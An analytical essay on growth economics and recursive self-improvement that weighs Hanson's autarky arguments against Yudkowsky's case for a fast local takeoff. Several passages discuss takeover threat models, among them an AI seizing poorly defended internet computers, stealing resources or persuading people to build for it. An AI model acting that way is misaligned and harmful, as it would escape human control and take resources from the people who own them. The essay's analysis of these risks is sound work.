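# Economic growth models of self-improvement: isolation, interaction and the pace of technological progress

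## What economists mean by growth, feedback and autarky

Growth economics studies why people today can produce so much more than their ancestors could, and why output has risen faster in some periods than in others. Most of its answers involve technology in a broad sense. People find better ways of doing things, and what they have already found affects how quickly they find more. Economists first wrote equations for this process in whole national economies. Writers on the future of technology now use the same equations to ask whether a small part of the world, such as a firm, a country, a laboratory or a computer program that works on its own code, can improve itself faster than the rest.

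*Dreams of Autarky*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson (2001), argues that people expect far too much self-sufficiency from future technology. It uses the term "local singularity" for an event in which one small project, starting with a tiny share of world resources, quickly outgrows the rest of the world. Others call this "foom" or a local takeoff. Assessing whether it could happen requires clear definitions of several terms that people often use loosely.

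### The vocabulary

A level is how much of something there is at a given moment, and a growth rate is the proportion by which it rises in a year. If a savings account holds $1,000 and pays 2% interest, the level is $1,000 and the growth rate is 2%. The doubling time is how long the level takes to double at that rate. It is approximately 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, or 35 years for the account. Charles Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a Nobel prize in economics, notes that US output per person has grown at about 2% a year for about 150 years. At that rate, output per person increases nearly twentyfold in 150 years.

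Even a constant growth rate can produce enormous change. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives the example of a virus whose carriers double in number every week. The number of carriers soon becomes huge, but the growth rate stays at 100% a week. Acceleration here means that the growth rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Technology improves mostly through ideas, which differ from other goods because they are nonrival, meaning that many people can use them at once without using them up. The Pythagorean theorem is nonrival, whereas an hour of a surgeon's time is rival, because if one patient has it, another can't. Jones also gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and a little sugar that saves children with diarrhoea. Once someone had discovered the right proportions, any number of parents could use them.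 Similarly, a second computer factory needs its own building and workers, but nobody has to invent the computer again. Doubling the workers and materials therefore doubles output, and doubling the stock of useful knowledge as well more than doubles it.

An idea can be nonrival without being freely available, because patents and trade secrets can keep others from using it for a time. When these protections fail, or nobody tries to use them, knowledge that one party produced raises the productivity of others who did not pay for it. Economists call this a spillover. A restaurant that invents a popular dish creates a spillover when the restaurant across the street starts serving it. Spillovers also cross borders. *International R&D spillovers*, a statistical study of national productivity, estimated that research done abroad raises productivity at home, and that the effect is stronger in economies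 more open to trade.

An elasticity measures how strongly one thing responds to another, in percentages. If using 1% more fertiliser, with land and labour unchanged, produces 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat with respect to fertiliser is 0.3. An elasticity below one means that output rises by a smaller percentage than the input.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a feedback loop as a case in which a system's outputs today return as its inputs tomorrow. A familiar example is a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker. The speaker amplifies a sound, the microphone picks up the louder sound, and the speaker amplifies it again. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this happens in steps. With the microphone 30 metres from the speaker, each step would last about a tenth of a second.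 If the amplifier is turned down far enough, the loop still exists, but each circuit returns less sound than the last and the noise dies away.

Finally, autarky, or self-sufficiency, means that a person, firm, machine or country produces what it needs without trade or exchange of ideas. A family on a remote island that grows its own food, makes its own tools and never hears from anyone comes close. Most real cases are partial. The space colonies in Hanson's essay could exchange any amount of data with Earth while importing only a tiny fraction of their physical inputs, so they would be autarkic in matter but not in information. A secretive laboratory that publishes nothing is less autarkic than it looks if it buys its machines on the open market and reads other people's papers, because it still receives goods and spillovers even though it gives no spillovers back.

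### One equation, three kinds of growth

Much of the mathematics in this debate grows out of one equation. Let $A$ stand for the level of technology. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{p}$$

The left-hand side is the amount of new technology per year. On the right, $A^p$ is existing technology raised to a power, and $k$ stands for everything else that goes into research, such as people, machines and money, which for now stays fixed. (Ord writes the power as $r$, a letter that other authors use for a related but different quantity.)

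The power $p$ is an elasticity. If existing technology rises by 1%, new technology per year rises by about $p$%. Existing technology supplies better tools for research, which raises $p$. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which leaves the harder ones and lowers $p$, possibly below zero.

Dividing both sides by $A$ turns the equation into one for the growth rate:

$$\text{growth rate} = k\,A^{p-1}$$

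Suppose technology starts at a level of 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, so $k$ is 0.10. When technology has doubled, the growth rate is 10% times $2^{p-1}$. If the power $p$ is 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.71 and growth has fallen to 7.1%. If $p$ is 1, the multiplier is 1 and growth is still 10%. If $p$ is 1.5, the multiplier is about 1.41 and growth has risen to 14.1%. The table extends these three cases, treating the 10% as a continuously compounded rate.

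| Power | Growth rate at the start | After technology doubles | After it doubles again | Time for first doubling | Time for second doubling | Level after 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 7.1% | 5% | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 3.8 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 14.1% | 20% | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 400 |

With a power of 0.5, the amount of new technology added each year rises over time, and is 41% higher once the stock of technology has doubled. The stock rises faster in percentage terms, so its growth rate falls. Better tools can therefore produce more discoveries every year while progress, measured as a percentage of the stock, slows down.

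With a power of 1.5, the equation predicts that technology reaches infinity in year 20. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. The sensible reading is that the equation may describe part of the growth path well, but that some factor it omits limits growth before year 20. One such factor is the time each circuit of the feedback loop takes. Ord shows that if each circuit needs some minimum time, technology can still outgrow every exponential curve, but it can't reach infinity by any particular date.

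Cunningham and colleagues describe growth with a power below one as "fizzling out", and treat a power of exactly one as a knife-edge. They describe growth with a power above one as self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising even though no outside input grows. They add that the power may change, so a system could accelerate for a while and then stop.

The condition about outside inputs matters in that definition. In the earlier case with a power of 0.5, growth dropped from 10% to 7.1% after one doubling. It could have stayed at 10% if $k$ had risen by 41% over the same period, for example because many more people had gone into research. This seems to be roughly how modern economies have kept growing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the power is well below one in industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress there has required ever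 more research effort. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) presents a model built to fit the record of the industrialised countries, in which the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population grows. We therefore can't tell from a growth record alone whether a system is improving itself or relying on growing outside inputs. The difference is crucial for a project that aims to leave the rest of the world behind, because those inputs come from the rest of the world.

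### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of self-improving AI often slide between claims of very different strength. Cunningham and colleagues complain that "recursive self-improvement" has meant several of them at once. The main ones are:

- Feedback: a technology contributes to its own improvement.
- Full automation: AI systems do all of the research that goes into better AI systems.
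- Self-sustaining acceleration: progress speeds up by itself, with no growth in outside inputs.
- Local takeoff: one small project leaves everyone else behind.

In a famous 1965 argument, the statistician I. J. Good inferred acceleration directly from automation, writing that a machine better than any human at designing machines would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* objects that the explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if some scarce input limits the feedback loop. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that goes further, from automation to local takeoff. In this view, the first actor to automate AI research could turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. Local takeoff may happen, but none of the other three claims is enough to establish it.

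Feedback is the easiest case because it is so common. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, states that "Positive feedback does not imply runaway growth." Computer chips are an example. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mention that better chips power better chip-design tools, which help engineers design better chips. That loop has been running for decades. Chip designers sell their products to the rest of the world, buy tools and materials from it, and have grown along with it, but none has come close to outgrowing it.

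Full automation sounds much closer to takeoff. But imagine a laboratory that hands all its research to software, running on a fixed stock of computers, and suppose the power in its case is 0.5. On the day of the switch its growth rate might triple, from 10% to 30%, because the software works faster than the staff did. From then on every doubling of its technology cuts the growth rate by 29%. After about 13 years the technology is nine times better and growth is back to 10%. The laboratory has gained a good deal and is still slowing down. With a higher power it would have kept its new pace or accelerated, and this is why Chan and colleagues make the course of progress after full automation depend on the returns to further research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, likewise find explosive growth only where the feedback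 loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. (Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI research has not yet reached the point of self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting closer.)

Self-sustaining acceleration is the hardest of the three to separate from local takeoff, because it favours the leader when countries exchange nothing. Suppose two such countries start with technology at 1 and 0.8, so that the leader is 1.25 times ahead, and both follow the equation above with the same $k$. After 19 years, the leader is about 1.12 times ahead if the power is 0.5, still 1.25 times ahead if it is 1, and 11 times ahead if it is 1.5. Ord warns that self-improvement could similarly widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival only a few months behind.

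That result depends on the two countries exchanging nothing. If each can use the other's ideas, both draw on one common stock, which accelerates just as before while the gap between them closes. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines the same problem for whole economies. Forethought first finds that accelerating growth lets the biggest isolated economy become almost all of the world economy. If countries can trade, however, an economy with 25% of world output that isolates itself falls behind, because the remaining 75% can form a trading bloc and grow faster. Copying makes it even harder for a leader to pull ahead, because the leader has to discover what the followers can imitate. Forethought still thinks that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology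 from spreading. That conclusion concerns a country like the United States or China, which starts out far larger than the small project of a local takeoff.

Growth has also accelerated without anyone being small and isolated. Open Philanthropy observes that the human economy has, on average, grown faster as it has become bigger. We can't tell from the acceleration of the whole economy alone whether any one part could have accelerated separately.

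A project can also outgrow the rest of the world without accelerating. If it starts at one ten-thousandth of the size of the rest of the world and grows at a steady 20% a year against the world's 3%, it catches up after about 60 years. But that gives everyone else a long time to buy from it, copy it or compete with it, and few people would call it a takeoff. To catch up within five years, the same project would have to double in size relative to the rest of the world about every four and a half months.

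## Hanson's argument that future technology will not be self-sufficient

Robin Hanson sent the first version of *Dreams of Autarky* to a mailing list of futurists in September 1999 and revised it two years later. He shared his readers' expectation of enormous technological change, but objected that they kept imagining a small part of the world economy becoming independent of the rest. Hanson discusses six such "dreams": space colonies, all-purpose nanotechnology factories, software with human common sense, a local singularity, anonymous digital credentials and private law. The last two concern reputations and rules rather than production, but he objects to them on the same grounds. For example, an employer who receives a certificate saying only that an applicant "went to a good school" will want to ask more questions.

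The essay is informal and Hanson doesn't number its steps. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

1. A worldwide division of labour made people rich.
2. Innovation in each part of the world depends on advances made in other parts.
3. Human minds evolved in small, largely self-sufficient tribes, so people overlook how much they now depend on strangers.
4. Small isolated producers are becoming more capable, but small connected producers are improving too and remain far ahead.
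5. People will therefore rarely choose to build isolated things, even where nothing in physics prevents it.

### Trade, research and the small tribe

Few dispute that specialisation makes people richer. Hanson points to the goods in any shop, which typically come from far away, as do their parts and the materials in those parts. People pay for all this transport because specialists who work near one another get much better at what they do. But he doesn't show that the division of labour has to be worldwide. A country of a hundred million people has room for a great many specialists, and a data centre running a hundred million copies of a program might too.

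Hanson relies more on the claim that innovation depends on outsiders. His example is the computer chip. Smaller chips keep getting harder to design, but progress continues because a richer world can afford to spend more on the problem. If each new generation of chips took twice as much research as the last, a world whose research budget doubled every year would produce one generation a year. An isolated laboratory with a fixed budget would take one year to produce the first generation, two more for the second and another four for the third. After 15 years, it would have produced four generations, while the world would have produced fifteen.

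But the isolated laboratory would keep up if each generation of chips also doubled the speed of its own researchers, as might happen if they were programs running on those chips. Hanson's argument therefore depends on an empirical assumption about how much of the improvement in research comes from outside. Apart from the chip example, the essay supports this assumption only with a remark that smaller isolated regions grew more slowly in the past.

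Hanson's claim about tribal minds offers a reason why people would find self-sufficient machines plausible whether or not they are. As evidence, he notes that people are surprisingly willing to restrict trade between nations, apparently without realising how much of their wealth depends on it. Blenkinsop (1999), in *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, suggested instead that a complicated world is easier to think about if one ignores most of the connections in it, and that Hanson had done this himself when he called organisms autonomous and left out their ecology. Hanson (1999) replied that he had meant organisms were relatively autonomous, compared with how dependent people are today.

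Either explanation would suit Hanson, but neither is evidence that a given forecast is wrong. In another message, he said he had been facing the question of why others' intuitions differed so much from his own. Even if Hanson is right about the bias, that doesn't undermine a belief in a local takeoff held for reasons unrelated to tribes.

The comparison between isolated and connected producers covers only their current productivity, but whether connected producers stay ahead also depends on how fast each side improves. If an isolated firm is one tenth as productive as its connected rivals but improves by 30% a year against their 5%, it overtakes them in about 11 years. Hanson can rule this out only if isolation slows improvement as well as lowering initial productivity, so his argument depends on the claim about innovation.

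### What a local singularity would require

In the 1999 draft, Hanson described a local singularity as the work of "a small group" that kept improving its own ability to make advances. A correspondent thought that the smallest credible candidate was a small country or a major corporation's laboratory, and that a large country was even more likely. Hanson called this fair and revised the essay so that the sudden advances come from a small country or a large corporation. Unlike a small group, a large corporation may employ tens of thousands of specialists, so it keeps much of the division of labour even when it isolates itself.

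Hanson then identifies two assumptions that anyone who expects a local singularity has to make:

- Overall progress in some technology depends only on advances in that same technology, and a small group of researchers can go on producing those advances at will.
- Great progress in that technology alone is enough to let the group take over the world.

Hanson wrote in 2001 that the world had not yet seen a self-sufficient technology. If a group with a superb program for designing chips has to buy new machinery from a supplier to make each generation, its progress also depends on the supplier's. And if it makes the best chips in the world but still needs customers, electricity and an army, the chips alone don't give it control of the world.

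The word "only" in the first assumption seems too strict, because a project doesn't have to be self-sufficient forever. If a laboratory's computers will last five years, its inability to build new ones hardly matters if it can overtake everyone in six months, but matters a great deal if it needs twenty years. A faster takeoff therefore requires less self-sufficiency, and Hanson's later work describes a very fast one. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* in which one AI system with a small supporting team starts with tiny resources and becomes more powerful than the rest of the world economy within "days to months".

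In the same passage, Hanson supposes that the AI becomes far better than everyone else at innovating, stealing resources, or some combination of the two. Including theft is a considerable change from the essay. A thief depends on other people's production as much as a customer does, but doesn't need their agreement. The argument that small groups can't produce everything for themselves is therefore much weaker if a group can take what it lacks.

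### Cheap machines and independent factories

Hanson's most concrete case is manufacturing. In *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler first described microscopic factories that would wander the landscape like bacteria, live off whatever materials they found and reproduce. He later came to favour a factory the size of a refrigerator, which would make any standard consumer item from a design file and a few chemical feedstocks. Hanson calls such machines, which could also copy themselves, "genie" factories.

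When Hanson wrote, manufacturing took about 15% of GDP, and the physical capital used in it, such as machines and buildings, took about 5%. Control of matter at the atomic level could directly make only that capital cheap. A factory that spends $15 million a year in the same proportions spends $5 million on physical capital and $10 million on everything else, including workers, materials and product design. If its machines and buildings became free, the factory would still have to pay $10 million a year, mostly to outsiders. For the economy as a whole, the same output would cost 5% less, and only 15% less even if all manufacturing were free.

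A genie factory would also have to remove most of the other $10 million. Hanson says this requires fully automating manufacturing inside a single device, including quality control, waste management and error recovery. He thought that would take artificial intelligence far beyond anything available at the time.

Hanson's percentages describe what people spent at the prices of the time. If machines cost almost nothing, people would use far more of them and would redesign production to save on whatever was still expensive, so the eventual gain could be much larger than 5%. Cost shares can also understate how much a factory depends on an input. It may spend almost nothing on a special lubricant but have to stop within a week of running out. The figures are therefore good evidence that a factory with cheap machines still depends on others, but they are a poor guide to how much cheap machines would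 speed up growth.

Five years earlier, Hanson had debated a related point with Dan Clemmensen, who expected molecular manufacturing to make local production of almost anything cheaper than shipping it, so that anyone who wished could drop out of the global economy. Hanson (1996) answered that efficient physical production isn't what drives the economy, since firms also pay to invent products, retool for them and market them. Someone whose home factory prints a phone for ten dollars could keep printing that phone for life, but would still depend on others to design new models.

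Hanson allows that production could become more local. In a later chapter, *Social Scenarios*, he treats generality as a matter of degree: a "general" plant might make most consumer goods, most household furniture, or just most mattresses. More general plants would use fewer kinds of inputs but would cost more to design. Where transport is expensive, production should take place at the nearest plant of the right type. Customers would then depend less on shipping companies but just as much on product designers.

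In a 2015 post, reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson considers how small a fully independent economy could be. He quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who doubted that a space habitat could maintain its infrastructure and culture with a population below "high-single-digit millions". Hanson agreed that the minimum is bigger for humans in space, but he expected it to be smaller for smart robots, in space or on Earth, especially if nanotechnology made production more local. Stross's number is a guess, and Hanson didn't offer one. Hanson's view is a notable concession, because it implies that two of the technologies discussed in *Dreams of Autarky* would, if they arrived, shrink the smallest group that can be self-sufficient.

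### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

In late 2008 Hanson argued about this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought that an AI could improve itself very quickly and leave everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary business plan for UberTool Corp, a company that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to spend millions on repeatedly improving them, selling a few minor patents along the way and keeping the main advances to itself. When its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it will suddenly emerge and "take over the world".

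Hanson says that tool type A "aids" tool type B if people use A when they improve B. These links can form a cycle, in which A aids B, B aids C, C aids D and D aids A. He says that tools can improve together especially quickly when the cycles are short and the aid is strong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of each improvement passes to the next tool, so that making A 10% better makes B 5% better. In a cycle of four tools, the original 10% improvement comes back to A as an extra 0.6%, and A's total gain is only about 10.7% after any number of further circuits. In a cycle of two, it comes back as 2.5%, and the total is 13.3%. If nine tenths of each improvement passes on, the total for the cycle of two is 53%. The gains continue without shrinking only if at least the whole gain comes back each time.

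Hanson thinks these favourable runs usually end quickly. By his count, at most three in human history had a large, lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy. He therefore asks what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of such an effect. World output is very roughly $100 trillion a year, so a one-in-a-million chance of controlling one year's output has an expected value of about $100 million. Yudkowsky replied that the invention would have to be of the same order as animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, though he thought farming set too low a standard. He added that he would be suspicious of an UberTool that talked about return on investment.

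A more ordinary reason to turn UberTool down is that it spends far too much on productivity for its size, as a commenter on the LessWrong page *Seq rerun a few background posts by Robin Hanson* points out. Firms divide their money between growing and becoming more productive. A trick that cuts costs by 1% saves $10,000 a year for a firm with costs of $1 million, and $10 million for a firm with costs of $1 billion. If the trick takes $100,000 of research to find, the small firm should wait for someone else to find it. The commenter adds that an AI might differ from such a firm. It might also be growing, for example by taking over computers on the internet, and its methods, with no humans in the loop, might be so unusual that nobody else had yet made the easy improvements.

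Hanson's real-world example is Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a skilled team that spent years trying to do it. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but he had understood the most powerful invention of the century long before most people. Hanson thinks that if such a lead were enough, Engelbart's team should have raced ahead. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

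Hanson's explanation is that an effective tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. The small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He doubts that travelling through time to see a modern computer would have made much difference to Engelbart.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. It comes from one laboratory that ran out of money, so we can't see what another ten years would have brought. The laboratory was also not much like UberTool, since Engelbart demonstrated his best ideas to a thousand potential imitators. Hanson says the tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving those tools, but he gives no measurement of this.

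Yudkowsky gave another explanation in the title of a post, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". Engelbart's tools changed how people pointed at text, stored it and sent it to one another, but barely changed the brains that had to think of the next tool. Suppose a designer works 40 hours a week and spends 8 of them handling documents. Tools that halved the time spent on documents would save 4 hours, so the designer could do about 11% more work. Tools that halved the 32 hours spent thinking would raise output by two thirds. In a comment on Hanson's list of factors that make competitors unequal, Yudkowsky proposed adding "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought this was part of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the term, and that he didn't see why AIs should have more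 cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

Yudkowsky's account fits the Engelbart case well, and it weakens the case as evidence about AI, because a program that rewrites its own methods of thinking would be changing something Engelbart left alone. The account doesn't show that such a program would succeed, which depends partly on where Hanson's thousands of small insights come from. If they come from hard thinking, a fast enough mind could produce them by itself, but if they come from people using a tool and running into problems nobody predicted, such as wrist pain after a month of using a mouse, the mind has to wait for the users.

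### The self-improving city and the betterness explosion

Hanson also uses the city as a comparison. *Is The City-ularity Near?* begins with the price of land around New York, about $5.5 trillion in 2002. Hanson puts the area's real estate at over 30% of the value of all real estate in developed countries, although his figures give a share closer to 27%. By 2006 his estimate of the land value had risen to $28 trillion. These numbers are uncertain, but his argument doesn't depend on their exact values. He argues that the land is valuable because of how the city is organised, that people settled most of that organisation in the days of horses and typewriters, and that no one really understands why it works so well.

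Hanson argues that minds, like cities, work well mostly through "getting lots of details right", and that no flash of insight supplies the details. He thinks this is why nobody worries that some very clever people will discover a deep mathematical theory of cities, use it to design a better city, and eventually build a war machine and enslave everyone else. In this scenario, each improvement to the city attracts more people, which makes every other improvement more valuable, and the profits pay for a better theory and a still better city. Hanson describes minds as vast structures whose parts depend on one another much as citizens do. Nobody knows enough to redesign such a structure from scratch, so it improves bit by bit.

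"The Betterness Explosion", which Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, dates to June 2011, is a similar joke about someone who discovers a general theory of how to make things better. They apply it to their health, their work and, above all, the theory itself, and before long they run the world. The story sounds silly because we don't expect one theory to improve both tea and government. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is likewise a label for being mentally better in many separate ways. A critic objected that betterness is too incoherent an idea to tell us anything, whereas intelligence could well have underlying mechanisms that someone might improve. Hanson replied that a comprehensive theory of intelligence is pretty much a comprehensive theory of betterness, and that such theories can exist but are unlikely to add great power.

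People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which looks like a sign of a single underlying quantity. In the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson argues that many distinct modules of the brain contribute to each task, so the scores would rise and fall together even without such a quantity. His explanation is possible, so the test scores can't settle whether the quantity exists. The passage makes fifteen such points. Muehlhauser calls Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea of a local explosion, but he agreed with a reader who complained that the underlying citations present a much weaker picture than the assertions.

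Both jokes are aimed at the idea of a flash of genius, but a fast takeoff might not need one. A laboratory with enough computers could run ten thousand versions of a program over a weekend, keep the best, and repeat this the next weekend, which nobody can do with a city like New York. The improvements could then be as small and numerous as Hanson expects and still arrive very quickly. The laboratory would need a reliable way to tell which version is better. This is easy for a program that plays chess, but much harder for one that is supposed to be good at everything, because nobody has a measure of betterness in general.

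### Intelligence in one mind and in a whole economy

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who doubts that AI will set off explosive growth, distinguishes between two senses of "intelligence", an individual's cognitive ability and the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The second also requires tools, factories, institutions and other people. Putting up a large building or sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes clever individuals, but no individual could do either alone.

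*When Machines Improve Machines* compares two models of growth. In the first, individual cognitive ability is by far the main limit on progress, so growth explodes once machines surpass people at enough mental tasks. In the second, human thinking is one limit among many, along with energy and manufacturing, and progress continues roughly on trend even after machines think better than we do. Vinding prefers the second model. He notes that human brains have not grown in the past 20,000 years, and some groups back then may have had brains 15–20% larger than today's average, yet people can collectively do far more now. On this view, tools have been used to improve tools for centuries, and Vinding concludes that whether intelligence can explode is basically the same question as whether the economy can.

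The history shows that enormous progress is possible without better brains, but it contains no period in which brains improved much, so we can't infer from it what better brains would do. Individual ability might also bring a good deal of collective ability. A program that is very good at persuasion, for example, could get people to build what it can't build itself.

Hanson does not fit neatly into either model, because he expects progress to be spread across many systems and firms but also thinks that AI could make the whole economy grow explosively. A 2013 post on the economics website Econlib supports his view that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, but expresses surprise that he finds superintelligence plausible at all. It also recommends learning about the world through observation rather than imagination. This advice is a problem for both sides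 of the debate, since UberTool and the self-improving city are also imaginary.

### Whether anyone would choose isolation

Hanson accepts that high levels of autarky are physically possible. But he argues that people will build isolated systems only if they think the benefits outweigh the costs, and he suspects they mostly won't. He compares this to how many people fantasise about a life of ease on a tropical island but very few go.

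Hanson's forecasts of what people would choose have a mixed record. He was right that self-sufficient space colonies were not imminent. But he also expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass for a human in conversation. Companies have since spent vast sums on general-purpose language models that can talk about almost anything. These models are still not self-sufficient, since they learn from text that millions of people wrote and run on chips from specialised suppliers.

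A more basic objection is that Hanson's tropical island is a poor choice for someone who wants to be comfortable, but not necessarily for someone who wants to dominate everyone else. That person may accept the income lost through isolation, just as UberTool's investors might accept terrible odds for a large enough prize. Hanson says that future software will "typically" depend on everyone else, but that could be true of every project except one, and one is enough for a local takeoff.

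This largely defeats the argument from choice, but a project that cuts itself off will still fall behind if it improves more slowly than the rest of the world, however much its owners want dominance. Against a determined actor, Hanson therefore has to rely on his claims that innovation depends on outsiders and that connected producers stay ahead. Those claims apply most strongly to a project that cuts itself off completely, and much less to a secretive laboratory that still buys machines and reads papers from outside.

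Yudkowsky raised another possibility in the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. More than one party can use a good design, but an AI that took over all the poorly defended computing power on the internet could then defend it against other AIs. Such an AI would have seized its inputs instead of buying or making them. It would still be running on machines that the rest of the world had built, and it would need a way to replace them as they wore out.

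## The argument for a sudden takeoff by one isolated project

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would lead to an intelligence explosion. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

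Good didn't say how large each step would be. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) makes this its central question. If each machine can build a successor 10% better than itself, the improvement never stops, but if each step is only half as large as the one before, the gains soon run out. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the assumption that the steps keep their size the "proportionality thesis".

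Good also assumed more than his argument needed. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection produced human intelligence without being able to write a computer science paper. A machine that was very good at designing AI might start the process of self-improvement even if it was bad at other things, such as persuading people. As an upper limit on the ability required, he imagines an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann that thinks faster, and about more things at once, than any human designers. If that AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't build something better than it either.

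### The level that stayed fixed

In a 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky argues that such a process would outrun historical growth rates. People have improved their tools and knowledge at an accelerating pace because each discovery opens the way to others, but the brain that makes the discoveries has hardly changed since before farming. Writing and science taught people to think better, though their effect was shallow compared with what the brain already did unaided. Yudkowsky calls the unchanged part a protected level. An AI that understood its own source code would have no such level, because it could improve the system that produces its improvements. He concludes that we can't use a graph of past progress against time to predict how fast such an AI would improve.

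Yudkowsky's simplest illustration is computer chips. Suppose researchers who think at a constant speed make computers twice as fast every 18 months. If the researchers were programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and all the doublings together would take 36 months. Yudkowsky calls this calculation naive, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed. But he thinks it contains an important hint, because a mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be strange if it still took 18 months to develop its next chip.

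The result changes greatly if part of the work doesn't speed up. Suppose building factories and waiting for tests take 9 of the 18 months. The second doubling then takes 13.5 months, the third about 11, and later ones approach 9, so progress levels off at twice its original speed.

Yudkowsky's reasoning is a form of what economists call the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, which holds that a trend may not survive a change in its causes. For example, economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was holding inflation down. When the bank stopped doing so to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect more inflation, and the trade-off shifted. The critique is a good reason to distrust an old trend, but it doesn't supply a new one, and Yudkowsky accepts that his predictions are only qualitative. Hanson objects that concepts nobody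 has tried out on familiar cases are a poor guide to unfamiliar ones.

Hanson tested the claim that changes to the thinking process matter most. If it were true, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, and writing and science should explain much of the rest. In the exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson says that humans, farming and industry brought changes of similar size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote hardly helped farmers. He suspects that the key to industry was networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. Yudkowsky replies that Hanson is overinterpreting him. The tests weaken Yudkowsky's ranking of past events, but none of them involves a mind that rewrites itself, because there hasn't been one.

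Hanson also pointed out that being able to change yourself doesn't give you the wisdom to do it usefully. Yudkowsky's own example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, illustrates this. If you run the compiler on its own code, it might become 50% faster, but a faster compiler doesn't find better optimisations, so the gain comes only once. Removing the fixed level is therefore not enough for a takeoff, because the rewritten program must also be better at rewriting.

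### How much each improvement returns

Yudkowsky calls the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning the extra thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. He compares it with the first nuclear reactor, which started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

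The delay before a return arrives matters as well as its size. An AI can rewrite its software quickly, whereas building a chip factory takes years. If the AI reinvests a gain of 0.1% every hour, its ability multiplies about 6,300 times in a year, compared with 100 times from a single hundredfold gain once a year.

Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. If each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, the process fizzles out. If it leads to slightly more than one, AI grows much as the world economy does, perhaps a good deal faster, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the total. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If it leads to many more, and quickly, there is an explosion. (A constant return above one gives a constant percentage growth rate, like the growth equation with a power of exactly one. For growth to keep accelerating, later rounds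 must return more or take less time.)

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Natural selection worked on our ancestors' brains in much the same way for millions of years, and it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If brains had been getting rapidly harder to improve, the later steps should have taken far longer. That record stops at humans, so it isn't direct evidence of how hard the next steps are. Yudkowsky replies that we know of no reason why the difficulty should jump just above our own level.

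Hanson reads the same history differently. In the passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reproduces, he says that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. If he is right, much of the most impressive gain in ability on record came from exchange between minds rather than from better individual minds. Yudkowsky treats how much each contributed as a question that needs analysis.

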